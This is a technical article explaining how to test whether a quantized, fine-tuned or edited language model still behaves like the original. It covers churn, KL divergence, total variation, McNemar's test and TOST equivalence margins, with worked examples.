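# Testing Whether a Modified Language Model Still Behaves Like the Original

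## What it can mean for two models to behave the same

Companies and researchers keep changing language models after the first training run. They correct an outdated fact, add a refusal for a newly discovered misuse, shrink the model to run on cheaper hardware, or replace last month's version with a better one. They usually want everything else to stay the same. Testing for behavioural equivalence means comparing the outputs of the model before the change (the original model) with those of the model after it (the modified model) to gather evidence of whether anything else changed. The behaviour that the developer set out to alter is the intended change, and any other behaviour that the modification alters is a side effect.

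The verdict depends heavily on what counts as "the same", because a language model does not hold one fixed answer to each prompt.

### From probabilities to text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A separate step, decoding, picks one token from this distribution. That token is added to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position.

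Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as the token's probability. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature raises the highest ones, and a high temperature evens them out. The most probable token comes up most often, but the sampled text soon diverges from the greedy text. If the top token has a probability of 0.45 at each of ten steps, sampling reproduces the greedy text about once in 2,900 attempts.

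### What people change

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller collection of examples, chosen to teach a subject, a style or a rule. It can adjust every weight or only a small set of added weights, and it can also change how the model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover.

A weight edit directly rewrites a small part of a model's weights, usually to change a fact. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe two well-known methods in *Beyond Tokens*: ROME, which alters a factual association, and its successor MEMIT, which can write thousands of them.

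A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. A piece of code called a hook adds it while the model runs. The aim is to strengthen or weaken some behaviour without changing the weights.

A safety patch is a change meant to stop a particular kind of harmful output without retraining the whole model. Developers can make one with a short round of fine-tuning, a weight edit or a steering vector. A common worry is that the patched model will also refuse harmless requests.

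Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen, which saves memory and running costs. The rounding shifts the weights slightly, and any resulting change in behaviour is unintended.

### Five senses of "the same"

In the strictest sense, two models behave the same if they produce identical text from the same prompt. Some systems need this, such as those that store a model's answers and reuse them. But with sampling, even the original model can produce different text each time it runs on the same prompt, so this standard only makes sense with greedy decoding or a fixed sequence of random draws.

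One step down is an identical output distribution, which means that after any given text, both models assign the same probability to every possible next token. Sampled answers may still differ, but each is equally likely to come from either model. Matching text under greedy decoding doesn't show that the distributions are identical, because the probabilities can shift considerably while the same token remains the most likely. The steps are ordered by how hard they are to meet in practice, and meeting one doesn't always imply meeting the next.

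In a still weaker sense, two models behave the same if they make the same decisions. A decision here is a choice read off from the output, such as the most probable token, the option picked in a multiple-choice question, or whether the model refuses. The models' confidence in that choice can differ by any amount that leaves the choice unchanged.

Equal scores are a still weaker form of sameness. If two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, they may miss the same 20 questions or two entirely different sets of 20, in which case only one of them is right on 40 of the questions. The net delta, the difference between the two totals, is zero either way, but churn, the share of questions whose correctness changes in either direction, can be anywhere from 0 to 40%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates capability metrics such as accuracy,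 which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics, which measure how far it has moved from the original. Someone who wants a drop-in replacement needs distance metrics, because even an improvement changes the model's behavior.

In the weakest sense, two models behave the same if none of their differences matter for a stated use. A translation service, for example, can accept different wording but not a missing "not". This is probably what most people want to know when they ask whether a model "still works". Of the five senses, only this one requires a description of the use before anyone can test it. Two customers with different uses can therefore correctly reach opposite verdicts about the same pair of models.

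The three middle senses match a division in the research literature. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts many of the measures that compare models by their outputs into those based on performance, on hard predictions (the class picked) and on soft predictions (the probabilities). It also notes that a single score per model hides most of the detail in how the two behave.

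A modification meant to change a model's behaviour has to fail the strict senses of "the same". If the edited model answers every question exactly as before, the edit did nothing. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) gives figures for an update that gave a Qwen-family model a new policy. The policy applied to 8.9% of the test queries, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions on those queries, so about 2.1% of all decisions would differ even if the update had changed nothing else. Given enough data, a test of whether the two models are equal will correctly find that they differ, but the developer learns nothing from that result. For edits, patches and fine-tuning, the useful question is whether behaviour stayed the same outside the intended change. Identical behaviour everywhere is the goal only for quantization and similar compression.

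### Measuring the distance between two distributions

When the two distributions are not identical, one needs a number for how far apart they are. Write P(v) for the probability that the original model gives to token v, and Q(v) for the probability from the modified model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

with the sum running over all tokens. It is the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the original's. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, it has no upper limit, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order matters: exchanging P and Q generally gives a different number.

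Total variation is

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

which always lies between 0 and 1. It equals the amount of probability that has to move from some tokens to others to turn P into Q. If both models sampled with their random draws coordinated as closely as possible, they would still pick different tokens in exactly this share of cases.

A position where the two models' most probable tokens differ is a token flip. It is tempting to assume that a larger divergence means a flip is more likely, but at a single position the reverse can happen. Take a vocabulary of three tokens:

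| | Original | Modified | KL (nats) | Total variation | Top token changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | yes |
| Clear favourite | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.10 | no |

The example with the clear favourite has nearly eight times the KL divergence and twice the total variation of the near-tie, but greedy decoding still picks the same token. This is because the top-two gap, the difference in log probability between the most likely token and the runner-up, was about 2.4 in its original distribution, compared with about 0.1 in the near-tie. To change the choice, 0.41 of the probability would have had to move from the favourite to the runner-up, and only 0.10 did.

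Which of the two changes is worse depends on the use. With greedy decoding, only the change to the near-tie produces different text. With sampling, the runner-up to the clear favourite appears in 18% of draws instead of 8%. If that token begins a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers has more than doubled even though the most likely token is still the same.

Both formulas compare the models at one position, after one particular text. If the models wrote freely, they would soon choose different tokens and then be continuing different texts. The usual remedy is teacher forcing, which feeds both models the same fixed text and compares their next-token distributions at every position. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) takes the fixed text from the original model's greedy answers or from natural writing, and averages KL divergence, total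 variation and flips over its positions. Teacher forcing isolates the differences at each position, but it doesn't measure how far the answers diverge once each model continues from its own output. It also doesn't show whether the changed tokens make the answers worse. Felicio found that two compressed copies with nearly the same flip rate can differ widely in accuracy.

### Same prompts, and the original against itself

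A test should give both models the same prompts and compare their results prompt by prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence of a difference between the students. A paired comparison applies this to models by taking the difference in their scores on each question and then averaging those differences.

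Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the gain as a formula. For n questions, the variance of the difference between two average scores is

( Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B) ) / n

and an unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance term. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. At a correlation of 0.9 it leaves a tenth. A modified model usually finds the same questions hard as its original does, so this is close to the best case for pairing.

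Pairing cannot remove the randomness in the models' answers. Wang calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the sampling of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

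Some disagreement would appear even if nobody had changed the model. Sampling is one cause, but greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable either. The way a server groups requests into batches slightly alters the low-precision arithmetic, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. The noise floor is how much the original model's outputs differ between runs on the same inputs. Usama and Qadir measure it by sending the unchanged model the same inputs in different batches, and they point out that nobody can certify a rate of changed decisions below that floor.

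Any comparison of the original model with the modified one also needs a run comparing the original with itself, under the same decoding settings and on the same hardware. If the modified model departs from the original on 3% of decisions and the original departs from itself on 3%, the result is not evidence of a change, but it doesn't rule one out. Random flips tend to go in all directions, while a side effect may shift every changed answer the same way, such as towards refusal, so the comparison should examine the direction of the changes as well as their number. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes the self-comparison a fixed part of its method, which it adapts from Kaplan's earlier work on changes that speed up a model. Kaplan's design also included positive controls, which are changes with a known effect that a working test should detect.

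### Why finding no difference proves little

Most familiar statistical tests assume that the two models are equal and look for evidence against that assumption. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, argues that detecting a difference and certifying its absence are separate tasks, and that a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference. Researchers using these tests can easily mistake a failure to detect a difference for equivalence, and they are most likely to do so when the evaluation has very few questions.

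*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports a comparison on a small Qwen model in which all 35 usable paired differences were exactly zero, giving a confidence interval of zero width. The paper warns that this does not establish equivalent behaviour. If a modification changed 8% of answers, 35 independent questions would still show no change about one time in twenty. In other settings of the same study, every score was 100, the maximum, so the differences were all zero and more questions of the same kind would not have helped.

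Conversely, a test with enough questions will detect a real difference even if it is far too small to matter, so a careful evaluator who uses more questions can get a worse-looking result. Evaluators can avoid both problems by choosing an equivalence margin, the largest difference they regard as immaterial, before running the test. They then conclude that the models are equivalent only if the data place the difference within that margin. The standard procedure for this is TOST, short for two one-sided tests.

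Anyone who tests for equivalence therefore chooses which inputs to use, which property of the output to compare, and how large a difference to tolerate, even if they don't write these choices down. The choice of inputs limits what the test can show, since two models can agree closely on easy questions and differ on unusual ones, as Klabunde and colleagues caution. The property can be any of those above, from the full distribution down to a total score. The tolerance has to be based on the intended use, because statistics can't determine it. Usama and Qadir require the developer to commit, before training the update, to the set of inputs on which behaviour may change, and they test for equivalence on the rest. Someone who chooses the inputs afterwards can nearly always find a set on which the two models agree.

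## Compressed models with nearly unchanged scores

Compression is a good first case because it isn't meant to change behaviour, so any difference between the compressed model and the original is a side effect. The usual evidence that there are no side effects is that the two models' benchmark scores differ by only a fraction of a point.

Two models with nearly the same score can still answer many questions differently. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that answers each question by picking from a fixed list of options. On 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit copy got six fewer right than the 16-bit original, a drop of 0.02 percentage points. But the copy got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong. On another 134 questions, both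 were wrong but picked different options. In total, 1,000 decisions changed, or 3.2%. Some of these changes came from the serving software, which also differed between the two runs. Making the same software switch with the uncompressed model changed 156 of its decisions.

### How broken and repaired answers cancel

Dutta and colleagues drew the field's attention to the problem in 2024. They introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so their flip rate is the churn. They compared models quantized with six schemes to the 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

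Rounding a model's weights makes some right answers wrong, but it also corrects about as many wrong ones, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. This happens because the model is less confident in its wrong answers. When Llama2-70b answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, its top option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it answered wrongly. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often. In one 4-bit copy, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. About a third of the changed wrong answers would become correct by chance, and usually more do, because the remaining options are not equally likely. The model has more right answers to lose but loses a smaller share of them, so the losses and corrections roughly balance.

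Singh measured how common this is. He collected published evaluations that list the result for every single question and matched compressed models with their originals, which gave 1,707 pairs of a model and a task, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0% and the median net delta 2.2 points, so churn was about five times as large. (Taking the ratio within each pair first gives a median nearer four.)

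In 145 of the 1,707 pairs, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, but in 128 of those it got a different set of questions right. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model tested on 198 geography questions got 34 answers wrong that it had gotten right before compression and 34 right that it had gotten wrong, so it scored 42.9% both times. Exact ties are more likely to happen by chance on such a short test, as Singh points out, so this pair illustrates cancellation but not its usual size. The median churn among the 145 pairs was 7.2%.

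Most of the record consists of models that hobbyists and small groups quantized in 2023. The other 309 pairs are newer Llama 3.1 models that one vendor compressed and evaluated itself. Compression changed far fewer answers in the newer models, with a median churn of 4.8% compared with 13.7%. Their net deltas are smaller by almost the same factor, so a model card for a modern compressed model still understates the number of changed answers about fivefold. People chose which comparisons to publish, so these results don't show how quantization behaves on average.

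Rababah, Qamar and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026). They measured the overlap between the questions that the original and the quantized model each get right, at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. The overlap usually showed a shift in behaviour even where accuracy and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) held steady.

### Testing for damage: McNemar's test

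Churn on its own doesn't show that a model has got worse, or even that anyone has changed it. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions and then repeated the run under various conditions, some of which should make no difference in theory:

| Change from the first run | Churn | Net delta (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
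| None (same command again) | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Different type of GPU | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit number format (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 0.000001 |

The two 8-bit versions have nearly the same churn, but only one of them lost accuracy. The p-values come from a version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for comparing two percentages measured on the same people or items. It begins by sorting the questions into four groups. Here is an invented example with 2,000 questions:

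| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Compressed right** | 1,300 | 80 repaired |
| **Compressed wrong** | 90 broken | 530 |

The 1,830 questions on which the models agree carry no information about which is better, so the test ignores them. If compression had done no net harm, each of the 170 changed answers would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's statistic is

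(broken − repaired)² / (broken + repaired)

which here is 10² / 170, or about 0.6. By convention, a result counts as significant when the statistic exceeds 3.84, which happens 5% of the time if there is no real difference. A split of 90 to 80 is well within what fair coins produce.

Kübler and colleagues calculate the coin-toss probability exactly and count only splits with more broken answers than repaired ones, since they want to detect damage. Their figures imply roughly 1,240 broken answers and 1,040 repaired ones for the version with the 8-bit attention and cache. Fair coins would give a split that lopsided about twice in 100,000 attempts. The drop of 0.79 points is therefore real, although it is small enough for many people to accept. On some of the individual benchmarks, the score did not fall at all.

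They also use these results to argue against measuring degradation by flips. A rule that rejected any model with at least 5% churn would reject the FP8 version, which shows no sign of being worse. Even an unchanged model flips some answers, and they see no principled way to say how many flips to expect when nothing has changed.

This is a good argument against using churn to measure damage, but a weaker one against using it to measure change. Testers can measure the noise floor, as Kübler and colleagues did, and the FP8 copy's 8.7% churn is far above the 2.8% maximum they found from harmless variations. So the FP8 copy did change, in ways that neither raised nor lowered its score. A buyer who cares only about quality can accept it, but a company whose customers rely on getting the same answers as before may not want to.

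The noise floor varies from one setup to another. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted servers with identical settings and compared the decisions on 2,400 questions. One serving program reproduced every decision. With the other, between 0 and 22 decisions changed, depending on the model and the number format, and the steadier formats were different for the 9-billion and 27-billion versions of Clef. Quantization to 4 bits changed 84 to 139 decisions, well above the changes from restarting. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend restarting the compressed model more than once. For one 4-bit format, comparing each pair of three runs gave differences of 4, 22 and 22 decisions, so comparing only the closest two runs would have put the noise floor at less than a fifth of its observed maximum.

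### Testing for equivalence: TOST

Because a McNemar test that finds nothing does not establish equivalence, TOST reverses the burden of proof. The tester begins by assuming that the models differ by at least the equivalence margin, and concludes that they are equivalent only if the data rule this out. The procedure has four steps:

1. Declare the margin before running the evaluation. Suppose it is 2 percentage points.
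2. Test whether the compressed model is worse by 2 points or more, and reject this only if the observed difference lies far enough above −2.
3. Test whether it is better by 2 points or more, and reject this only if the observed difference lies far enough below +2.
4. Declare equivalence if both tests reject.

"Far enough" means 1.645 standard errors, which limits the risk of a false rejection to 5% in each test. The standard error is the typical distance between the difference observed on this set of questions and the true difference. Each question contributes −1 if compression broke the answer, +1 if it repaired the answer and 0 otherwise. When the net delta is small, the variance of these values is almost exactly the churn, so for n questions

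standard error ≈ √(churn / n)

In the invented example, the churn is 170 / 2,000, or 8.5%, and the standard error is 0.65 points. The observed difference is −0.5 points, which is 1.5 points (2.3 standard errors) above −2 and 2.5 points (3.8 standard errors) below +2. Both tests reject, so the two models are equivalent at a margin of 2 points.

A quicker way to get the same result is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. This interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. It is a 90% interval rather than the more familiar 95% one because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

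Now suppose the tester had used only 400 questions and compression had broken and repaired answers at the same rates:

| | 2,000 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Broken / repaired | 90 / 80 | 18 / 16 |
| Observed difference (points) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| McNemar's test | not significant | not significant |
| 90% interval (points) | −1.6 to +0.6 | −2.9 to +1.9 |
| Equivalent within 2 points? | yes | not shown |
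| Equivalent within 1 point? | not shown | not shown |

The smaller evaluation is compatible with a loss of almost 3 points, and it shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Anyone who reads only the net delta and the significance test would miss this and find the two evaluations equally reassuring.

Most published evaluations are too small to show whether a compressed model matches the original. At a margin of 2 points, Singh could certify 4.9% of the older pairs as equivalent and found a significant difference in 26.5%. Among the newer pairs, 17.2% could be certified as equivalent and 6.1% differed significantly. The evaluation supported neither conclusion for 69% of the older pairs and 78% of the newer ones.

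The two conclusions can also both be true. With 20,000 questions and the same rates, the invented example would have 900 broken answers and 800 repaired ones. McNemar's statistic would be 5.9, which is significant, and the 90% interval would run from −0.8 to −0.2 points, well inside a margin of 2 points. The tester would have detected a loss, but one too small to matter by their own margin.

### How many questions the test needs

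Before running an evaluation, a tester can work out how many questions it needs for a reasonable chance of passing. Suppose the true difference is zero. The test against a loss passes if the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors above the lower margin. The observed difference will vary around zero, and in 80% of evaluations it will be no lower than −0.842 standard errors. The test therefore passes 80% of the time if the margin is as wide as these two distances together:

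margin = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(churn / n)

Solving for the number of questions gives the formula that Singh uses:

n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / margin )²

He applies it to two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with the quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ. The versions scored 74.3% and 73.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version was right and the other wrong on 17.66% of the questions, 9.1% in one direction and 8.5% in the other. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives (2.487 × 0.420 / 0.02)², or 2,730 questions, but the evaluation had 1,000. At that rate of disagreement, the 90% interval from a single run of 1,000 questions extends 2.2 points in each direction, so even versions with identical scores would have failed the test.

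The estimate of 2,730 questions is optimistic. The value 0.842 gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of passing, but equivalence requires passing both, which happens only about 60% of the time when the true difference is zero. Raising the value to 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing both and increases the requirement to about 3,780 questions. If one version is actually a point worse, only 1 of the 2 points of margin is left for sampling error, and the requirement rises to about 10,900.

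For the same reason, halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. By Singh's formula, certifying a typical compressed model on MMLU takes 2,164 questions at a margin of 2 points and 8,656 at a margin of 1 point.

The formula doesn't include the benchmark's difficulty. GPQA, a very hard science benchmark, needs only 749 questions at a margin of 2 points, because compression typically flips 4.8% of the answers there, compared with 14.0% on MMLU. So a tester can't guess the right number of questions from their difficulty and has to measure the churn first.

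Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computing time by dropping questions that both models always get right or always get wrong, since these add nothing to a McNemar test. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and dropped the questions whose result never varied. This removed nearly half of the benchmark but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that a 4-bit version produced. Dropping half the questions roughly doubles any difference in percentage points, so the margin in a TOST has to grow in proportion.

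### When the comparison depends on something else

The GPTQ and AWQ figures come from an experiment in which Singh tested whether repeating a comparison between two compression methods would give the same result. Both methods use a small calibration sample of ordinary text to decide how to round the weights. Singh drew five samples of 128 passages each from the same collection of web text and used each sample with both methods. He did this for four models on two benchmarks, giving eight model-benchmark pairs.

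In five of the eight cells, changing only the calibration sample changed which method scored higher. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, AWQ scored 4.7 points higher than GPTQ with one sample and 1.8 points lower with another. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the choice of questions explains only a small part of that difference. Three of the five reversals occurred on GSM8K, where the evidence is weaker. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each comparison is more than a point, so those reversals might not recur on a larger set. Averaging over the five calibration samples made the ranking much steadier in most cells.

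A passing result on an equivalence test applies only to the compressed file that the tester evaluated. If the vendor quantizes the same model again with the same method but a fresh calibration sample, the new copy needs its own test.

It also makes the comparison between two compressed models the hardest to judge by score. In the eight cells, the churn was typically 12.7 times the net delta, compared with roughly four times between compressed models and their originals. Two versions at the same precision tend to score very close together, so more of the changes cancel out and fewer show in the score. People look at this comparison when they choose which version to download.

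The choice of scoring rule can affect a score more than compression does. Evaluation software has to find the final answer in the text that a model writes, and a widely used package offers two rules for this on GSM8K. The stricter rule rejects an answer with a dollar sign in front of the number. When Singh scored the same 1,000 outputs of an uncompressed Qwen2.5-1.5B under both rules, accuracy was 0.232 under the stricter rule and 0.566 under the other. Prompt format had about as much effect as compression. On 200 questions, changing the format flipped 24% to 32% of the results, and quantizing the same model flipped 29% on average. This was a small exploratory study of one model, but the risk is general. If someone takes the original's score from an old report and runs only the compressed model, a difference in settings can create a gap or conceal one. Singh also found 36 comparisons on a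 public leaderboard where the compressed model and its original had not answered any of the same questions.

### What publishers report

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original or negligibly worse. They came from official model cards, vendors' documentation and research papers, including the papers that introduced GPTQ and AWQ. None of the publishers had declared a margin in advance. Ten of the claims used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a numerical result, such as the percentage of the original's score that the compressed model kept.

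None had released the question-by-question results behind the claim either, although three had released them for other benchmarks. A reader who thinks an evaluation was too small can run a larger one, but without the individual results, readers can't count how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in the evaluation the publisher relied on.

Of the eleven claims that came with enough information to check the size of the evaluation, ten had evaluations large enough for a margin of 2 points. The exception was the GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 questions when the formula requires 2,010. Singh doesn't hold this against the paper, because no publisher reports churn. He had to estimate it from similar models, and with a slightly lower estimate, 1,838 questions would have been enough. Many of these claims may well be true, then, and some publishers could probably have certified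 them with data they already had.

The audit has its own weaknesses. Language-model agents extracted the claims in two separate sessions, Singh settled the disagreements himself, and no second person checked the readings. Sixteen claims are also too few to show how common these gaps are across the field.

### Who should set the margin

A margin of 2 points means accepting up to 20 additional wrong answers in every thousand. That may be fine for a program that suggests titles for emails. For a service that sorts 100,000 insurance claims a day, it allows up to 2,000 more daily mistakes. The right margin depends on how serious a mistake is, so whoever will suffer the consequences is best placed to set it. In practice, the researcher or vendor who runs the test sets it, and a wide margin makes their own model easier to certify.

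One vendor in Singh's audit declined to set a threshold because "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact". That is a fair reason not to impose a single margin on everyone, but it is also a reason to publish the interval and the individual results so that users can apply their own margins.

Researchers sometimes take the margin from a rule of thumb. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a small trained model with GPT-4o mini using listeners' ratings on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference runs from +0.002 to +0.229, which is within the chosen margin of 0.25. The researchers justify this margin on the grounds that a common convention, half the standard deviation of the ratings, would have allowed 0.44. That convention is based on how much the ratings vary, not on how large a difference listeners would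 mind. The choice of margin also affects the result, since the same interval would have failed with a margin of 0.2.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) made a similar choice in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, where they compared five designs for a small language model and set a margin of 0.03 in prediction loss. The largest observed difference was 0.023, and all ten pairs of designs passed, though the difference was statistically detectable in six of them. With a margin of 0.02, at least one pair would have failed, and the paper could not have claimed that all five designs perform equally well.

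The margin also has a practical lower limit. When Kübler and colleagues moved the unchanged Llama model to a different type of GPU, its score on one benchmark rose by 0.53 points. A half-point margin on that benchmark would be smaller than this difference.

When the tester chooses the margin matters as much as how large it is. In the invented example with 2,000 questions, the interval ran from −1.6 to +0.6. A tester who had declared no margin beforehand could see this interval and then announce that the models are "equivalent within 1.6 points". With 400 questions, the same tester could have announced equivalence within 2.9 points. Every evaluation passes at some margin, however bad the compressed model is, so passing at a margin chosen after seeing the interval provides no evidence.

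The number itself is still informative. It is an exclusion bound: the data rule out differences larger than 1.6 points, with the usual 5% risk of error. Whether a loss of 1.6 points would matter is a separate question, and the bound doesn't answer it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report such bounds under their proper name. They gave two versions of a judge model the same background facts and checked whether this narrowed the gap between their scores. The gap moved by 0.06 standard deviations, and their test excluded effects of 0.143 or more, which is where the 90% interval ends. Readers can then decide for themselves whether an effect of 0.14 would be worth caring about. (Judged behaviour needs further precautions, which come up with the fine-tuned models later on.)

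The opposite mistake is to use the observed difference as the margin. No model could pass such a test, because an interval centred on −0.5 always extends beyond −0.5. Singh made a version of this mistake in an earlier release of his audit, where he treated each publisher's largest reported difference as if the publisher had promised it as a margin. This raised the number of evaluations that looked too small from one to five. He later withdrew the analysis because a measured result is not an agreed tolerance.

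### What equivalent accuracy leaves out

The Clef result at the beginning of this section would pass TOST. With 436 broken and 430 repaired answers among 31,275 questions, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −0.17 to +0.14 points. The compressed model is therefore equivalent to the original in accuracy at a margin of 0.2 points, yet it makes a different decision on one question in 31. Adding questions would narrow the interval but would not reveal these changes, because TOST on accuracy tests only the net difference, in which broken and repaired answers cancel.

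Broken and repaired answers that offset each other in the score matter most when they belong to different people or different kinds of request. Blagojevich and Sunderland used a benchmark that asks the 9-billion-parameter version of Clef to recognise what a customer wants, or notice that the request fits none of the available categories. The two 4-bit copies changed 0.2% of the decisions on ordinary requests but 2.0% to 2.6% on requests that fit no category. An 8-bit copy became measurably worse at noticing requests that fit no category, while its accuracy on ordinary requests stayed about the same. A tester who expects such differences can run a separate equivalence test for each group, but each group then needs the full number of questions required for one test.

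Neither accuracy nor churn counts a switch from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues found that including these switches raised the number of changed answers on multiple-choice benchmarks by roughly 20% to 40%. Such a switch may be harmless in an exam, but in a system that routes support tickets, sending a complaint to the wrong department is a different mistake from deleting it.

A model can also change even when its answers stay the same. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-bit model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures in *Before the Flip*. Compression barely changed its accuracy and flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers. But the scores behind the answers could still shift towards those the model gives when average image data replaces the actual picture, which suggests that it was relying less on what the picture showed. Detecting this shift requires comparing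 probabilities, for example with KL divergence, rather than counting right answers.

The evaluations in Singh's record are in English and consist mostly of multiple-choice or short-answer questions, so equivalent scores on them don't show how a compressed model writes a long explanation or when it refuses a request. Dutta and colleagues tested their compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended, two-turn conversations, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Models whose accuracy had looked intact wrote noticeably worse answers than the originals, and the ones with the most flips did worst.

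## Perturbed copies compared token by token

A benchmark records one decision per question, but a model makes one at every token of its answer. Comparing two models at each token yields thousands of observations from a few prompts and can detect changes that don't affect the final answer. Felicio made this comparison for 802 altered copies of 19 open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

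Each copy differs from its original in one of nine ways. Three methods round the weights, and three prune them by setting some to zero. Another rounds the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Of the last two, one deletes whole layers and the other adds random noise to the weights. The text came from five corpora: school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU), a mixture of GSM8K with MMLU questions in Portuguese, and two sets based on Wikipedia articles. Felicio used teacher forcing throughout, so each copy read the same text as its original.

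The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the total variation averaged over the text. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average total variation of 0.03 therefore changes the most likely token at roughly 3% of positions. KL divergence doesn't give this share directly, because the share grows with the square root of the divergence.

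### What happens when a small change doubles

Suppose that two tokens compete at some position with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which is a top-two gap of 0.41 nats. Here is what happens as a modification narrows that gap:

| Gap narrows by (nats) | New probabilities | Total variation | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.576, 0.424 | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.551, 0.449 | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| 0.4 | 0.501, 0.499 | 0.099 | 0.0196 |

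Each time the shift doubles, total variation roughly doubles and KL quadruples. KL varies smoothly and has its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so for small shifts it grows with the square of the shift.

None of these shifts flips the top token, although a shift of 0.5 would. Over a long text the gaps come in all sizes, and a shift of 0.1 can only flip positions where the gap is below 0.1. Doubling the shift brings about twice as many positions within reach. If ρ is the share of positions per nat of gap, measured close to a tie, then

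flip rate ≈ ½ · ρ · (average size of the shift)

The factor of ½ is there because only a shift that narrows the gap can cause a flip, and compression narrows gaps about as often as it widens them. Across 372 copies, the median share of narrowing shifts was 50.4%. With ρ at 0.2 and an average shift of 0.1 nats, 1% of tokens flip.

Since the number of flips grows with the shift and KL grows with the shift squared, the number of flips grows with the square root of KL. Felicio measured average exponents between 0.48 and 0.53, depending on the corpus. The rule holds up to about 0.25 nats, which covers most 4-bit models. It fails completely at 2 bits, where nearly every token flips.

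This explains why flips and total variation rise together, but not why their ratio is close to one. When only two tokens compete, a small shift in their logit gap changes each token's probability by p(1 − p) times the shift, where p is the probability of either token. This change is a quarter of the shift at an exact tie and less as the gap widens. Adding these changes up over evenly spread gaps gives a total variation of ½ · ρ · (average shift). This equals the flip rate, although flips occur only at a few near-ties and total variation accumulates in small amounts across many positions.

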